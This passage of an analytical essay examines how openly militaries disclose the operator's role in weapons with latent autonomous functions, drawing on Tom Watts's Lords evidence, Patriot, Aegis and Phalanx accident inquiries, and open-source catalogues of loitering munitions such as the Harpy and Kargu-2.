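# Transparency about how people operate weapons with latent autonomous functions, and its effect on public misunderstanding

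## Latent autonomous functions and the case for more transparency

Many weapons now in service can search for, choose or attack targets without waiting for a person, although the armed forces that own them say they do not use them that way. The armed versions of the Altius 600 and 700, built by the American company Anduril, are an example. They are loitering munitions, expendable drones that wait over an area and then dive onto a target. Anduril has marketed the Altius with an "operator on the loop", meaning that the drone can run the whole mission, including the attack, while a person watches and can step in. In 2023, however, the company's chief executive described a stricter arrangement, in which the drone finds a possible target and an operator decides whether to attack or abort. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) makes this comparison,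 and describes some current weapons as able to operate fully autonomously but limited to a lesser role "by doctrine and policy alone".

A photograph of an Altius would not show which arrangement a unit follows or whether its doctrine has changed, so outsiders depend on what the owners tell them. In April 2023, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to a House of Lords committee, Tom Watts urged the British government to tell them more, arguing that ambiguity about the operator's role risks misleading the public. His argument depends on a few terms that officials, engineers and journalists use in different ways.

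### Definitions

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials usually call Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without ...". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, describe this as the most commonly cited definition, but add that there is no accepted test for whether a weapon is fully autonomous. Other governments define the term differently. The American wording dates from January 2023, and a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

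The Pentagon counts a weapon as autonomous if it can attack without further input, even if a supervisor watches it and is able to override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is one that "is intended to only engage" targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Because the first definition depends on ability and the second on intention, a drone that could choose its own targets, but whose owner never means to let it, arguably fits both. The Pentagon goes by intention when it decides which weapons need approval from its most senior officials.

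A weapon has a latent autonomous function if it can select or attack targets without human approval, or engineers could easily enable it to, but its owner has switched the function off, restricted it or says nobody uses it. Watts uses the phrase without defining it. The Phalanx gun on British warships already has the function, since it can engage incoming missiles by itself once the crew puts it in automatic mode. The Switchblade 300, a small loitering munition, might need an upgrade, since its maker says the operator must approve each strike. People could disagree about how easy the upgrade must be for the function to count as latent.

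A weapon's operating mode determines which steps of an attack the machine performs and which need a person. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it attacks on its own unless a supervising person stops it, so it will still fire if that person falls asleep.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" with its supervised autonomous one. The match is loose because, under the Pentagon's directive, an operator may select a whole group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general type of tank. A person can therefore be in the loop in the Pentagon's sense without approving an attack on each vehicle separately.

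### Four separate facts

People who argue about such a weapon often run together four facts that can vary independently of one another.

| Fact | Question | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What is the weapon technically able to do without a person? | Design documents and tests |
| Setting | Which operating mode is it in? | The configuration of that weapon at that moment |
| Rules | What do law, policy and orders permit? | Published policy, together with orders that may be secret |
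| Practice | What do operators do when they use it? | Logs, recordings, interviews with crews |

Suppose a reporter asks a defence minister about a new drone and the minister answers, "An operator approves every strike." Suppose also that crews always leave the software's approval step on, but could turn it off in a menu. The answer is true, but many listeners will wrongly conclude that the drone cannot attack without approval, because they take a statement about how crews set and use the drone as a statement about what it can do.

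A sales brochure can cause the opposite mistake. The manufacturer truthfully advertises that the drone can complete a mission alone, and a reader concludes that armies already let it do so. The minister did not lie either, but the minister's audience now thinks the weapon is less autonomous than it is.

Rules are also an uncertain guide to practice. US commanders must use a weapon in line with its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous, but this requirement does not show what crews actually did. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, described a congressional watchdog's report that the department's AI weapons and projects do not always adhere closely to its own guidelines. The report concerns how the Pentagon builds these systems and does not show that any operator broke a rule, but it is a reason for caution about inferring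 conduct from policy. The Pentagon has also never directly stated that it is not deploying offensive, fully autonomous weapons, although Just Security reads current US policy as not authorising them.

### Judgment and control

A person can approve an attack without thinking about it, and even a full record of who pressed which button would not show this. The United States made this point in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discusses lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

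The paper distinguishes human control over the weapon from human judgment over the use of force. Control means operating the machine, while judgment, as the Congressional Research Service explains it, is broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. An operator may have meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon and still be "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" that the machine recommends. The US officials wrote that such an operator exercises little, if any, judgment.

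Conversely, a commander who confines an autonomous weapon to the grounds of an enemy headquarters has decided where force may fall, even though nobody approves the individual shots. The officials also cited a US Air Force safety system that takes over an aircraft when it detects an imminent collision with the ground, then returns control once the danger has passed. The pilot loses control for a few seconds, but the outcome is the one the pilot wants.

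From this the United States concludes that weapons should allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the standard in Directive 3000.09, and that a focus on control would obscure the real difficulties. The reflex example is a good one, and people who want a human in every loop need to answer it. But the US standard is hard to define. US officials call "appropriate" a flexible term that varies with the weapon and the situation, and they argue that less human involvement may suit some defences against incoming missiles. Watts calls the standard ambiguous and possibly elastic.

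In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make it more specific. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's draft defence bill would require that operators can supervise a weapon and intervene or stop it, and that the system keeps records of its target selection data and logic. Hepworth and colleagues note that the GGE now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

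The distinction makes disclosure harder than it looks. A government can establish from a weapon's design whether an approval step exists, and can easily disclose this. To assess operators' judgment, an outsider would want to know how long they take over each decision and what they see on the screen. The share of recommendations they reject would help a little, though a low share could mean either careless operators or good recommendations. An army can therefore report truthfully that a person approves every strike without disclosing how much thought went into the approvals. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics raised a closely related worry at a hearing in Washington in September 2026.

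### Watts's proposal

In evidence submitted on April 10, 2023, Watts, a researcher at Royal Holloway, University of London, asked the government to release more information, where possible, about human-machine interaction in weapons with latent autonomous functions. This interaction covers how the operator and weapon divide the work of detecting, selecting, approving and firing, and who can stop an attack, with what information and how much time. He said a US presentation to the GGE on C-RAM, a system that defends bases against rockets and mortar shells, could serve as a template. Armed forces probably already have much of this information. Directive 3000.09, for instance, requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, such as ones that show which actions are theirs and which are the system's.

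He starts from the fact that weapons with autonomous functions are already in wide use. He cites research suggesting that the way militaries operate them has shaped what counts as appropriate human control, and he wants policymakers to study that experience as well as future weapons. He and Ingvild Bode, a researcher on autonomous weapons, had catalogued the functions of air defence systems and loitering munitions around the world, using manufacturers' marketing, defence ministries' factsheets, reports by non-governmental organisations and the news. He wrote that such material gives researchers a general idea of how a weapon could use autonomy, but does not let them determine firmly whether a particular weapon does so in practice. They also generally cannot say whether it is an autonomous weapon system, because they cannot verify the operator's role in authorising a strike.

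Watts bases his proposal on the claim that this ambiguity "risks producing popular misunderstandings" about Britain's approach. As an example, he cites a British doctrine publication, which stated that the country "does not possess armed autonomous aircraft systems" and had no intention of developing them. Britain had meanwhile ordered the Switchblade 300, and officials of its manufacturer had claimed that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". He thought commentators might one day speculate that an upgrade would let the drone find and strike targets by itself. They would have less to guess at if the ministry explained what the operator does.

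Watts's argument shifts somewhat between how people operate a weapon and what the weapon can do. He also recommends that Britain align its definition with the American one, which classifies a weapon by whether it could go ahead without an operator's approval, whatever the operator's usual role. Outsiders often cannot verify that capability either, so his conclusion still holds. But if a ministry took up his proposal and described only what its operators do, the public still wouldn't know what its weapons can do without them.

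Several steps in the argument are empirical claims, and some have better evidence than others. The best supported is the claim that outsiders cannot verify the operator's role, since Watts tried to do so across two classes of weapon. The Pentagon's reluctance to share information also supports this claim. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson declined to discuss the review process for any particular weapon, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as largely unforthcoming.

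It is less clear that the gap in information produces false beliefs. Watts wrote of a risk and cited no survey, and his illustration is a prediction that commentators will speculate, though their speculation might turn out to be right. The claim is also hard to test, because researchers can identify a belief as false only if they know the truth, and outside researchers cannot know it when a government keeps the operator's role secret. Surveys therefore have to ask about weapons and policies that governments have already described, where the ambiguity Watts wrote about is smallest.

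The proposal also assumes that disclosure would reduce misunderstanding, which requires people to come across the information, understand it and believe it. The history of Directive 3000.09 gives reason for doubt. The Pentagon published the text online, yet in March 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still correcting news reports that US policy prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. However, the directive is a general policy written in bureaucratic prose, and Watts was asking for accounts of how people operate particular weapons, which might well work better. Testing this would require comparing people who have read such an account with people who have not. Whether governments can release enough detail without helping an enemy is another factual question, which Watts's "where possible" leaves open.

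Watts also values transparency for a reason that does not depend on whether it changes public beliefs. It helps academics and civil society organisations hold the ministry to account, and he quotes the ministry's commitment to be as transparent as national security allows. Parliament may have a right to know how operators work with a weapon even if that knowledge does not change any voter's mind. His claim that transparency builds public trust, by contrast, is empirical. It is also in tension with the aim of correcting false beliefs, because people who wrongly think that a weapon cannot attack without approval may trust the ministry less once they learn that it can.

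## How operators work with these weapons

Watts wanted governments to explain how people and weapons divide the work of an attack. That work has about eight steps: searching an area, detecting an object, tracking its movement, classifying it as a threat or not, selecting it as a target, approving the attack, firing, and stopping the attack if it turns out to be a mistake. Modern air defence systems normally search, detect and track automatically, and the operating mode mainly determines whether a person or the machine approves the attack. Loitering munitions vary more. An operator steers some of them by video all the way to the target, while others search for targets without an operator from the moment of launch.

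| Step | Air defence, semi-automatic mode | Air defence, automatic mode | Radar-hunting munition | Camera-guided munition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, detect, track | Machine | Machine | Machine | Operator, watching video, with help from software |
| Classify | Machine proposes, operator checks | Machine | Machine, by matching radar signals | Operator |
| Select | Operator, from what the machine shows | Machine | Machine, within limits that people set before launch | Operator |
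| Approve | Operator | Nobody, though an operator may object | Nobody after launch | Operator |
| Fire | Machine, on the operator's command | Machine | Machine | Machine, on the operator's command |
| Stop | Operator withholds approval or, with some missiles, aborts in flight | Operator halts the engagement, if there is time | Usually nobody | Operator waves the drone off |

### Air defence systems

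Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. Watts told the Lords committee that it can reportedly track six targets at once. In automatic mode it fires by itself, so the crew make their main decision before the attack, when they switch that mode on. Someone can still stop the gun while it is firing.

The United States has explained to the GGE how C-RAM works. It puts a version of the same gun on a trailer to protect bases on land. According to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, a command system links the guns, each of which can fire 4,500 rounds a minute, to radars and alarms. A base can use the alarms without the guns, and the system warned of more than 2,500 rocket and mortar attacks in Iraq and Afghanistan. If the software produces a false track, an alarm sends people to a shelter for a few minutes,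 but an automatic gun could fire at a friendly helicopter. A statement that C-RAM was "active" at a base would not show which of these risks its commander had accepted.

The crew of Patriot, a long-range missile system, works in a control station and sees a symbol on a radar screen for each object in the air. Software chooses each symbol by comparing the object's flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot, on and off, for more than 35 years, wrote that semi-automatic mode keeps the operator in the loop, while automatic mode leaves the operator on the loop. In both modes the operator can abort the missile in flight. His main objection to automatic mode is that it is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence how the software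 conducts an engagement, short of stopping it.

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. The mode was therefore a latent autonomous function, and only an instruction kept crews from using it. Engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded air where mistakes of identity are much more likely. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched the mode on against Iraqi Scud missiles because ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complicated for an operator to direct step by step. Engineers had by then upgraded Patriot to hit such missiles, but the automatic mode had been there from the start. If an official had said in 1985 that a soldier approved every Patriot launch, the statement would probably have been true at the time but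 out of date by 1991.

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, connects a ship's radar, screens and missiles. Less public information is available about its modes. A US Navy specification for combat system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, requires the manuals to describe manual, semiautomatic and automatic ways of assigning threats to weapons, but it covers combat systems in general. An anonymous web page, *AEGIS Combat System (AI)*, describes a mode called Auto Special that engages every detected threat without human authorisation, but this is weak evidence for so specific a claim. The United States told the GGE only that Aegis, like Phalanx and Patriot, is a defensive autonomous weapon system with functions that help it target incoming missiles.

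Automatic modes of this kind are common. A working paper from CNAS, a Washington think tank, counted at least 30 countries with defences that can run autonomously under human supervision, for use against attacks too fast for a person to respond to.

In all these systems the supervisor depends on an interface of screens, buttons and alarms to follow the machine and override it. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations disarmament institute UNIDIR, warned that operators may trust such a system too much or too little. In air defence, a crew that trusts Patriot too much may shoot down a friendly aircraft, and one that trusts it too little may hesitate and let a missile hit the troops it is protecting.

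### Loitering munitions

The Harpy, an Israeli drone first developed in the 1980s, searches for signals from enemy air defence radars and dives onto one it finds. It can search for two and a half hours and travel more than 300 miles, according to Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*. The HARM, a homing missile for attacking the same kind of target, can fly for about four and a half minutes and 55 miles, so whoever fires it needs a good idea of where the radar is. A Harpy can also look for radars that nobody has located yet, which is why Brookings compares such drones to airborne mines.

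Puscas lists three practical ways to control an autonomous weapon: limiting what it may attack, limiting where people use it, and keeping a person involved during use. Nobody approves the Harpy's final dive, so commanders rely on the first two. Its sensor responds only to objects that give off a radar signal, and commanders can launch it only where they expect enemy radars and no friendly ones. People have to make these choices before launch.

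Early decisions are riskier with the Harpy than with the HARM because its flight lasts more than thirty times as long, giving circumstances more time to change. In a 2018 paper that discusses this problem in general, though not this Israeli drone, the United States said that an attack on an authorised target can still count as "unintended" if, for example, the two sides agree a ceasefire between the authorisation and the strike. Pentagon policy therefore requires weapons to finish their attack within the period the commander intended or, if they can't, to break off or ask an operator for further input.

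Camera-guided munitions give the operator much more to do. With a small one such as the Switchblade, the operator watches the drone's video, approves the strike and can call it off if a civilian comes into view. The drone flies for only about 15 minutes, so one person can follow the whole mission. A Patriot crew sees a symbol chosen by software instead of a picture of the target.

This arrangement needs a working radio link, which an enemy will try to jam. Under Pentagon guidance quoted in an Army article on MilitarySpot, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that loses communications must not select targets that an operator has not already selected. The wording appears to let the weapon continue towards a target the operator did select, even though no operator can then call it off. Brookings notes that requiring approval makes the weapon less useful in these conditions. Manufacturers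 therefore have a military reason to build drones that can finish an attack alone. The disputed reports about the Kargu-2 in Libya concerned drones said to need no link to an operator.

### Time for a veto

Air defence crews often have far less than 15 minutes. Suppose a radar picks up a projectile 2,000 metres away, flying straight at a base at 250 metres a second. It will land in 8 seconds (2,000 ÷ 250). The numbers are illustrative, and the three deductions are assumptions, not measurements of C-RAM or any other system.

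| Stage | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Flight time from detection to impact | 8.0 |
| Assumption: the machine tracks and classifies the projectile | −3.0 |
| Assumption: the gun must open fire this long before impact | −2.0 |
| Assumption: the operator notices the alert and presses a button | −1.5 |
| Left for deciding | 1.5 |

In a second and a half, an operator can glance at a symbol and perhaps recall that a helicopter is due, but can't call anyone. The time to decide depends heavily on the projectile's speed and the distance at which the radar detects it. If the radar detects the projectile at 4,000 metres, the flight takes 16 seconds and the operator has 9.5 seconds to decide. If the projectile flies at 500 metres a second from the original distance, it lands after 4 seconds, but the assumed deductions total 6.5 seconds, so human approval would come too late.

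If an operator hesitates for too long, a gun that needs approval will not fire and the projectile gets through, while a gun that does not need approval will fire.

Even this calculation overstates the time that the supervisor of an automatic gun has to intervene, because it assumes that the gun waits until the last useful moment to fire. If the gun fires as soon as it has classified the projectile, the operator has no time to veto the shot after classification unless they have already seen the track forming on the screen. Designers could build in a delay, but the gun would lose several seconds of shooting. Commanders who want real control over such a weapon have to exercise that control beforehand, by deciding when to switch on the automatic mode and in which directions the gun may fire.

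Longer-range systems allow crews more time. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give the flight times of two Iraqi missiles that Patriot crews faced as three to four minutes and six to seven minutes, although a crew would have only part of that time to decide. The best-known accidents all involved Patriot or Aegis, and in most of them the crew had at least a minute, so the speed of the weapon alone cannot explain them.

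### What official inquiries found

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing. But members of the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, reported a fighter descending towards the ship. The captain decided to fire a little under four minutes after learning of the aircraft. The inquiry pointed to stress, fixation on the task and crew members unconsciously distorting the data to fit what they expected.

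*AEGIS Combat System (AI)* calls this "the most studied case of autonomous weapon misidentification". People made the misidentification, despite having correct data available, and a captain gave the order. Anyone who learned of the case from that page would think the weapon had acted more autonomously than it did.

In the Patriot accidents of 2003, by contrast, the software was wrong and the crews believed it. On the night of March 22, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both airmen. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew saw a symbol on the radar screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They interrogated the aircraft's identification equipment, which sends a coded reply identifying it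 as friendly, and got no answer. The equipment had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit, and the Patriot battery had not loaded one of the two codes that might have identified the aircraft.

The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had taught them little about recognising false alarms. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were also very broad, because programmers had based them on missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. The American investigation reached a similar view, finding that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*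 (2004).

The British summary does not name the operating mode. It says that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that someone approved the shot, whereas Hawley traces both 2003 accidents to the Army's decision to rely on automatic mode. The summary also lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the causes. The ministry meant that the battery lacked its own communications equipment and reached its headquarters only by a radio relay. FlightGlobal reported that the system had been "operating in autonomous mode". The magazine also mentioned the communications equipment, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that the battery had fired by itself.

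The second accident, in which a Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, is a clearer case of automatic fire. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. As Hawley tells it, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which in effect added an approval step, since nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false ballistic missile on the screen. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18.

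The missile would not have flown without a person's order, but the person who gave it did not mean to attack anything. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, blamed automation bias for the crews' readiness to believe the software. He defined this bias as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. It makes people monitor a system less carefully and accept its recommendations without thinking. He traced it to the Army's training and staffing rather than to careless soldiers. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training never included this warning, and the Army assigned inexperienced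 people to key positions. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised the training as rote drill and judged the crews' standard too low for such a lethal weapon.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, pointed out that real targets were rare. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. US Patriot units mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties, but these made up 18 per cent of the units' 11 engagements. Patriot could therefore identify nearly every passing aircraft correctly, and a crew could still have good reason to doubt it when a missile symbol appeared. The board described Patriot's operation as largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks, and recommended more operator involvement and control.

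In a more recent case, on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected, and the other narrowly missed a second jet. The ship also tracked a third friendly jet but did not fire at it. The US Navy published its inquiry in December 2025.

The crew's screens were misleading, though in a different way from the Patriot's. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported that the jets were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly" because the ship's identification equipment and its data link with other units had been failing for weeks. According to The Washington Times (2025), the watch had just changed and the new operators did not know about the identification fault. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18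 Super Hornet* explains that the ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed. The crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, which the Houthis in Yemen had been firing at the strike group that night.

The investigators nevertheless placed most of the blame on people. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) quotes their finding that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The inquiry was harsher than the British Tornado inquiry about whether people had time to act. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports its finding that people on watch across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. Someone called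 over the radio for the shooting to stop, but the battle watch captain didn't order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

Training was a large part of the explanation. TWZ reported that in the 45 days before the accident, the Gettysburg had spent only seven with the rest of the strike group, whose aircraft it was supposed to protect. Neither the Navy's summary nor these press accounts of the heavily redacted report give the operating mode of Aegis. Both describe the launch as the captain's decision, so it was probably not automatic, but readers cannot tell how much of the sequence the software carried out before and after that decision.

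The official summary also leaves out much of the equipment's role in the accident. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the accident to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members challenging a mistake. It does not mention the identification equipment or the data link. Yet a senior officer told reporters that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, and another said that the identification problem had affected other ships too. People who read only the summary would not learn that the crew's equipment had also been failing.

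The public has even less information before an inquiry reports. In March 2026 three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences and said that the cause was under investigation. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* named a Patriot missile as the likely cause, but acknowledged a report that blamed a fighter jet. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* also pointed to a fighter, citing people familiar with the matter. If those people are right, the New Lines article drew a lesson about AI from an accident that a pilot caused.

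### Nominal supervision or poor training

People who have studied these accidents disagree about whether better crews would have prevented them. Watts summarised one position for the Lords committee, drawing on *Meaning-Less Human Control*, the study of air defence systems that he and Bode published in 2021. As automation took over more tasks, the operator changed from an active controller into a passive supervisor. On some occasions operators appear to have lost track of the situation around them and no longer understood how the system was choosing its targets. Bode and Watts argue that the remaining role is very small yet impossibly demanding, because the supervisor has little to do most of the time but must make a quick, well-informed decision at the critical moment.

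The United States was more hopeful in its 2018 paper to the GGE. Citing studies of the Patriot shootdowns, it said that operator error can often cause such failures, and that better training and closer adherence to established procedures and doctrine could prevent them. Pentagon policy accordingly requires the services to certify that operators have been trained in a system's capabilities and procedures.

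The inquiries support half of that answer. Every investigation of the Patriot and Gettysburg accidents found fault with training. But following procedures more closely would not have saved the Tornado, because according to both the British and American accounts, the Patriot crew that shot it down had followed its rules of engagement. Those rules and the firing doctrine were among the causes. The American reading fits the Gettysburg accident better, since investigators found that the crew had departed from procedures it was supposed to know.

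Hawley's view is closer to that of Bode and Watts, though he does not oppose highly automated weapons and thinks large missile attacks require them. He argues that people are very bad at watching a reliable machine for long periods and then stepping in at the right moment. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's investigation, described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". For about 20 years the Pentagon had required "positive human control" over such systems without clearly defining it, and in Hawley's experience officials would declare the requirement met even if someone did little more than sit at the console. He considers an automated system with a badly trained crew to be fully automated in practice, and he is no longer sure what training would be adequate.

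After 2003, the Army accepted that Patriot can be wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire, and taught crews to question the software's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script. This is the best evidence that training cannot solve the problem, but it is not conclusive, because he also reported that the Army had not substantially lengthened training and still moved operators on before they became proficient. The remedy that the United States recommended to the GGE may have failed, or the Army may never have fully tried it.

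Accident reports are a poor basis for choosing between these views, because nobody holds an inquiry when an operator correctly rejects a false track. For instance, the published accounts do not explain why the Gettysburg's crew did not fire at the third jet. Exercises would provide better evidence. An army could insert false tracks without warning, vary the crews' training and the time available, and record how often operators stop the attack. If well-trained crews caught most of the false tracks when they had a minute but almost none when they had two seconds, each side would be right about some of the weapons. Operators of Phalanx and C-RAM would then have to exercise their judgment before the shooting starts, whereas Patriot and Aegis crews could do so during an engagement.

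## What outsiders can establish from open sources

After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, naval investigators could compare the crew's accounts with the data Aegis had recorded. Researchers who study loitering munitions rarely have operators' accounts or recorded data. They work from brochures, press releases, news reports, and battlefield photographs and videos. These sources can reveal a good deal about what a weapon can do, but little about which operating mode it was in or what its operator did.

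### A catalogue of 24 loitering munitions

*Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023), published in the month that Watts wrote to the Lords committee, describes 24 loitering munitions from companies in ten states. It draws on official and commercial publications, news reports, earlier catalogues and open-source intelligence on social media. In the accompanying report, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) explain that they turned first to makers and ministries where they could, because media reports may contain mistakes or deliberate falsehoods. Native speakers helped them with Chinese and Russian material.

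Bode and Watts chose the 24 weapons in their catalogue rather than sampling at random, so their totals don't describe the world's arsenals as a whole. They wanted to include established producers (eight of the weapons are Israeli and four American), some newer producers, and weapons that armies had used in combat. They also included a few weapons that never entered service, such as the British Fire Shadow. They left out the Iranian Shahed-136, partly because they had too little information about its automation.

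Some researchers record whether each weapon has particular functions, so that they can count them. Heather Roff, for instance, coded 284 weapons for 18 autonomous capabilities. Bode and Watts instead wrote a short description of each weapon under three headings: autonomous attack, human control over targeting, and autonomous flight. A description can show where sources contradict one another, which a yes or no would hide. The drawback is that they report several findings as "most" or "many" without giving a number.

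All 24 weapons appear to have some ability to navigate by themselves. Makers advertise most of them as having a human in the loop, and a majority reportedly let the operator call off a strike. At least eight, including the Kargu-2 and both versions of the Switchblade, appear to have software that recognises targets or objects, although Bode and Watts could not verify this. They conclude that the munitions they examined seem to have a "latent capability" to find and attack targets without further human help. Elsewhere in their report, they attribute this ability only to "some" or "many" weapons, which fits their evidence better.

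Finding recognition software in a weapon does not prove that the weapon has a latent autonomous function, because software that outlines a truck on a screen may only help an operator choose the truck as a target.

Brochures do not clearly distinguish between choosing a target and flying to one that an operator has chosen. The Polish company WB Group advertises a "fully autonomous attack mode" for its Warmate drone, but says that the mode works on selected targets. The Israeli company Elbit calls its SkyStriker "fully autonomous" and says in the same sentence that the drone strikes targets designated by an operator. In both cases the operator probably picks the target and the drone flies itself there, which the Pentagon would class as semi-autonomous. Michael Horowitz, whom Bode and Watts quote, observed that when makers of loitering munitions promote their weapons' autonomy, it is often of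 this kind.

Claims can also spread from a single weak source. Journalists and analysts often write that the KUB, a Russian loitering munition, uses artificial intelligence to recognise targets. Bode and Watts traced this claim to a 2019 factsheet from the drone's maker, ZALA Aero, that describes recognition software but does not mention the KUB. Someone who finds the claim in ten articles might think it well established, though all ten could rely on the same factsheet.

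### Why the operator's role is hard to verify

Watts and Bode had not used the weapons or watched anyone test them, and they call their entries indicative rather than definite. They generally could not classify the weapons because, as Watts told the Lords committee, outsiders cannot verify the operator's role. For example, the operator of a camera-guided drone might approve an attack by pressing a button at a control station that no outsider sees. The drone might be unable to attack without that approval, or the crew might be able to switch the requirement off, and a bystander would see the same dive in either case.

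Rules of engagement, which tell troops when they may use force, are usually secret too. Bode and Watts therefore could not tell whether armies use any latent functions that the weapons have.

The Harpy is easier to classify because it has a radar seeker and no camera, so an operator has no picture of the target to inspect. Its maker openly calls it a "Fire and Forget autonomous weapon". Its successor, the Harop, can home in on radars but also carries cameras, and its maker describes it as having a human in the loop. In 2016 an Armenian official said that an Azerbaijani Harop had hit a bus and killed seven military volunteers. Some people later wondered whether the seven were the first victims of a "killer robot". They were not if an operator chose the bus on a video screen, as the maker's description implies, but no public evidence settles whether one did.

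Outsiders can get even a weapon's hardware wrong. Taiwan's Chien Hsiang closely resembles the Harpy. The catalogue lists cameras among the Chien Hsiang's sensors, but the accompanying report groups it with the Harpy as a weapon without cameras. The discrepancy matters because a camera would let an operator check the target.

The two publications also differ in how confidently they describe the operator's role in using the KUB drone, although the same researchers wrote both from much the same evidence. Its maker says the drone attacks coordinates, which an operator enters by hand or takes from a targeting sensor's image. Some analysts believe operators can also load pictures of a type of target for the drone to find. The catalogue treats both methods as consistent with a human in the loop, whereas the report says it is unclear whether anyone checks the object the drone finds before the drone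 attacks.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that a drone attacked people by itself comes from two paragraphs in a 548-page report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which was investigating breaches of an arms embargo. The report, dated March 8, 2021, describes how forces of the Government of National Accord, with Turkish support, drove back Khalifa Haftar's army in 2020. Their weapons included the Kargu-2, a seven-kilogram, four-rotor drone from the Turkish company STM. It can fly for about half an hour.

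The Panel wrote that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops "were subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged" by larger armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems". It gave the Kargu-2 as an example of these systems, alongside other loitering munitions. It said the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

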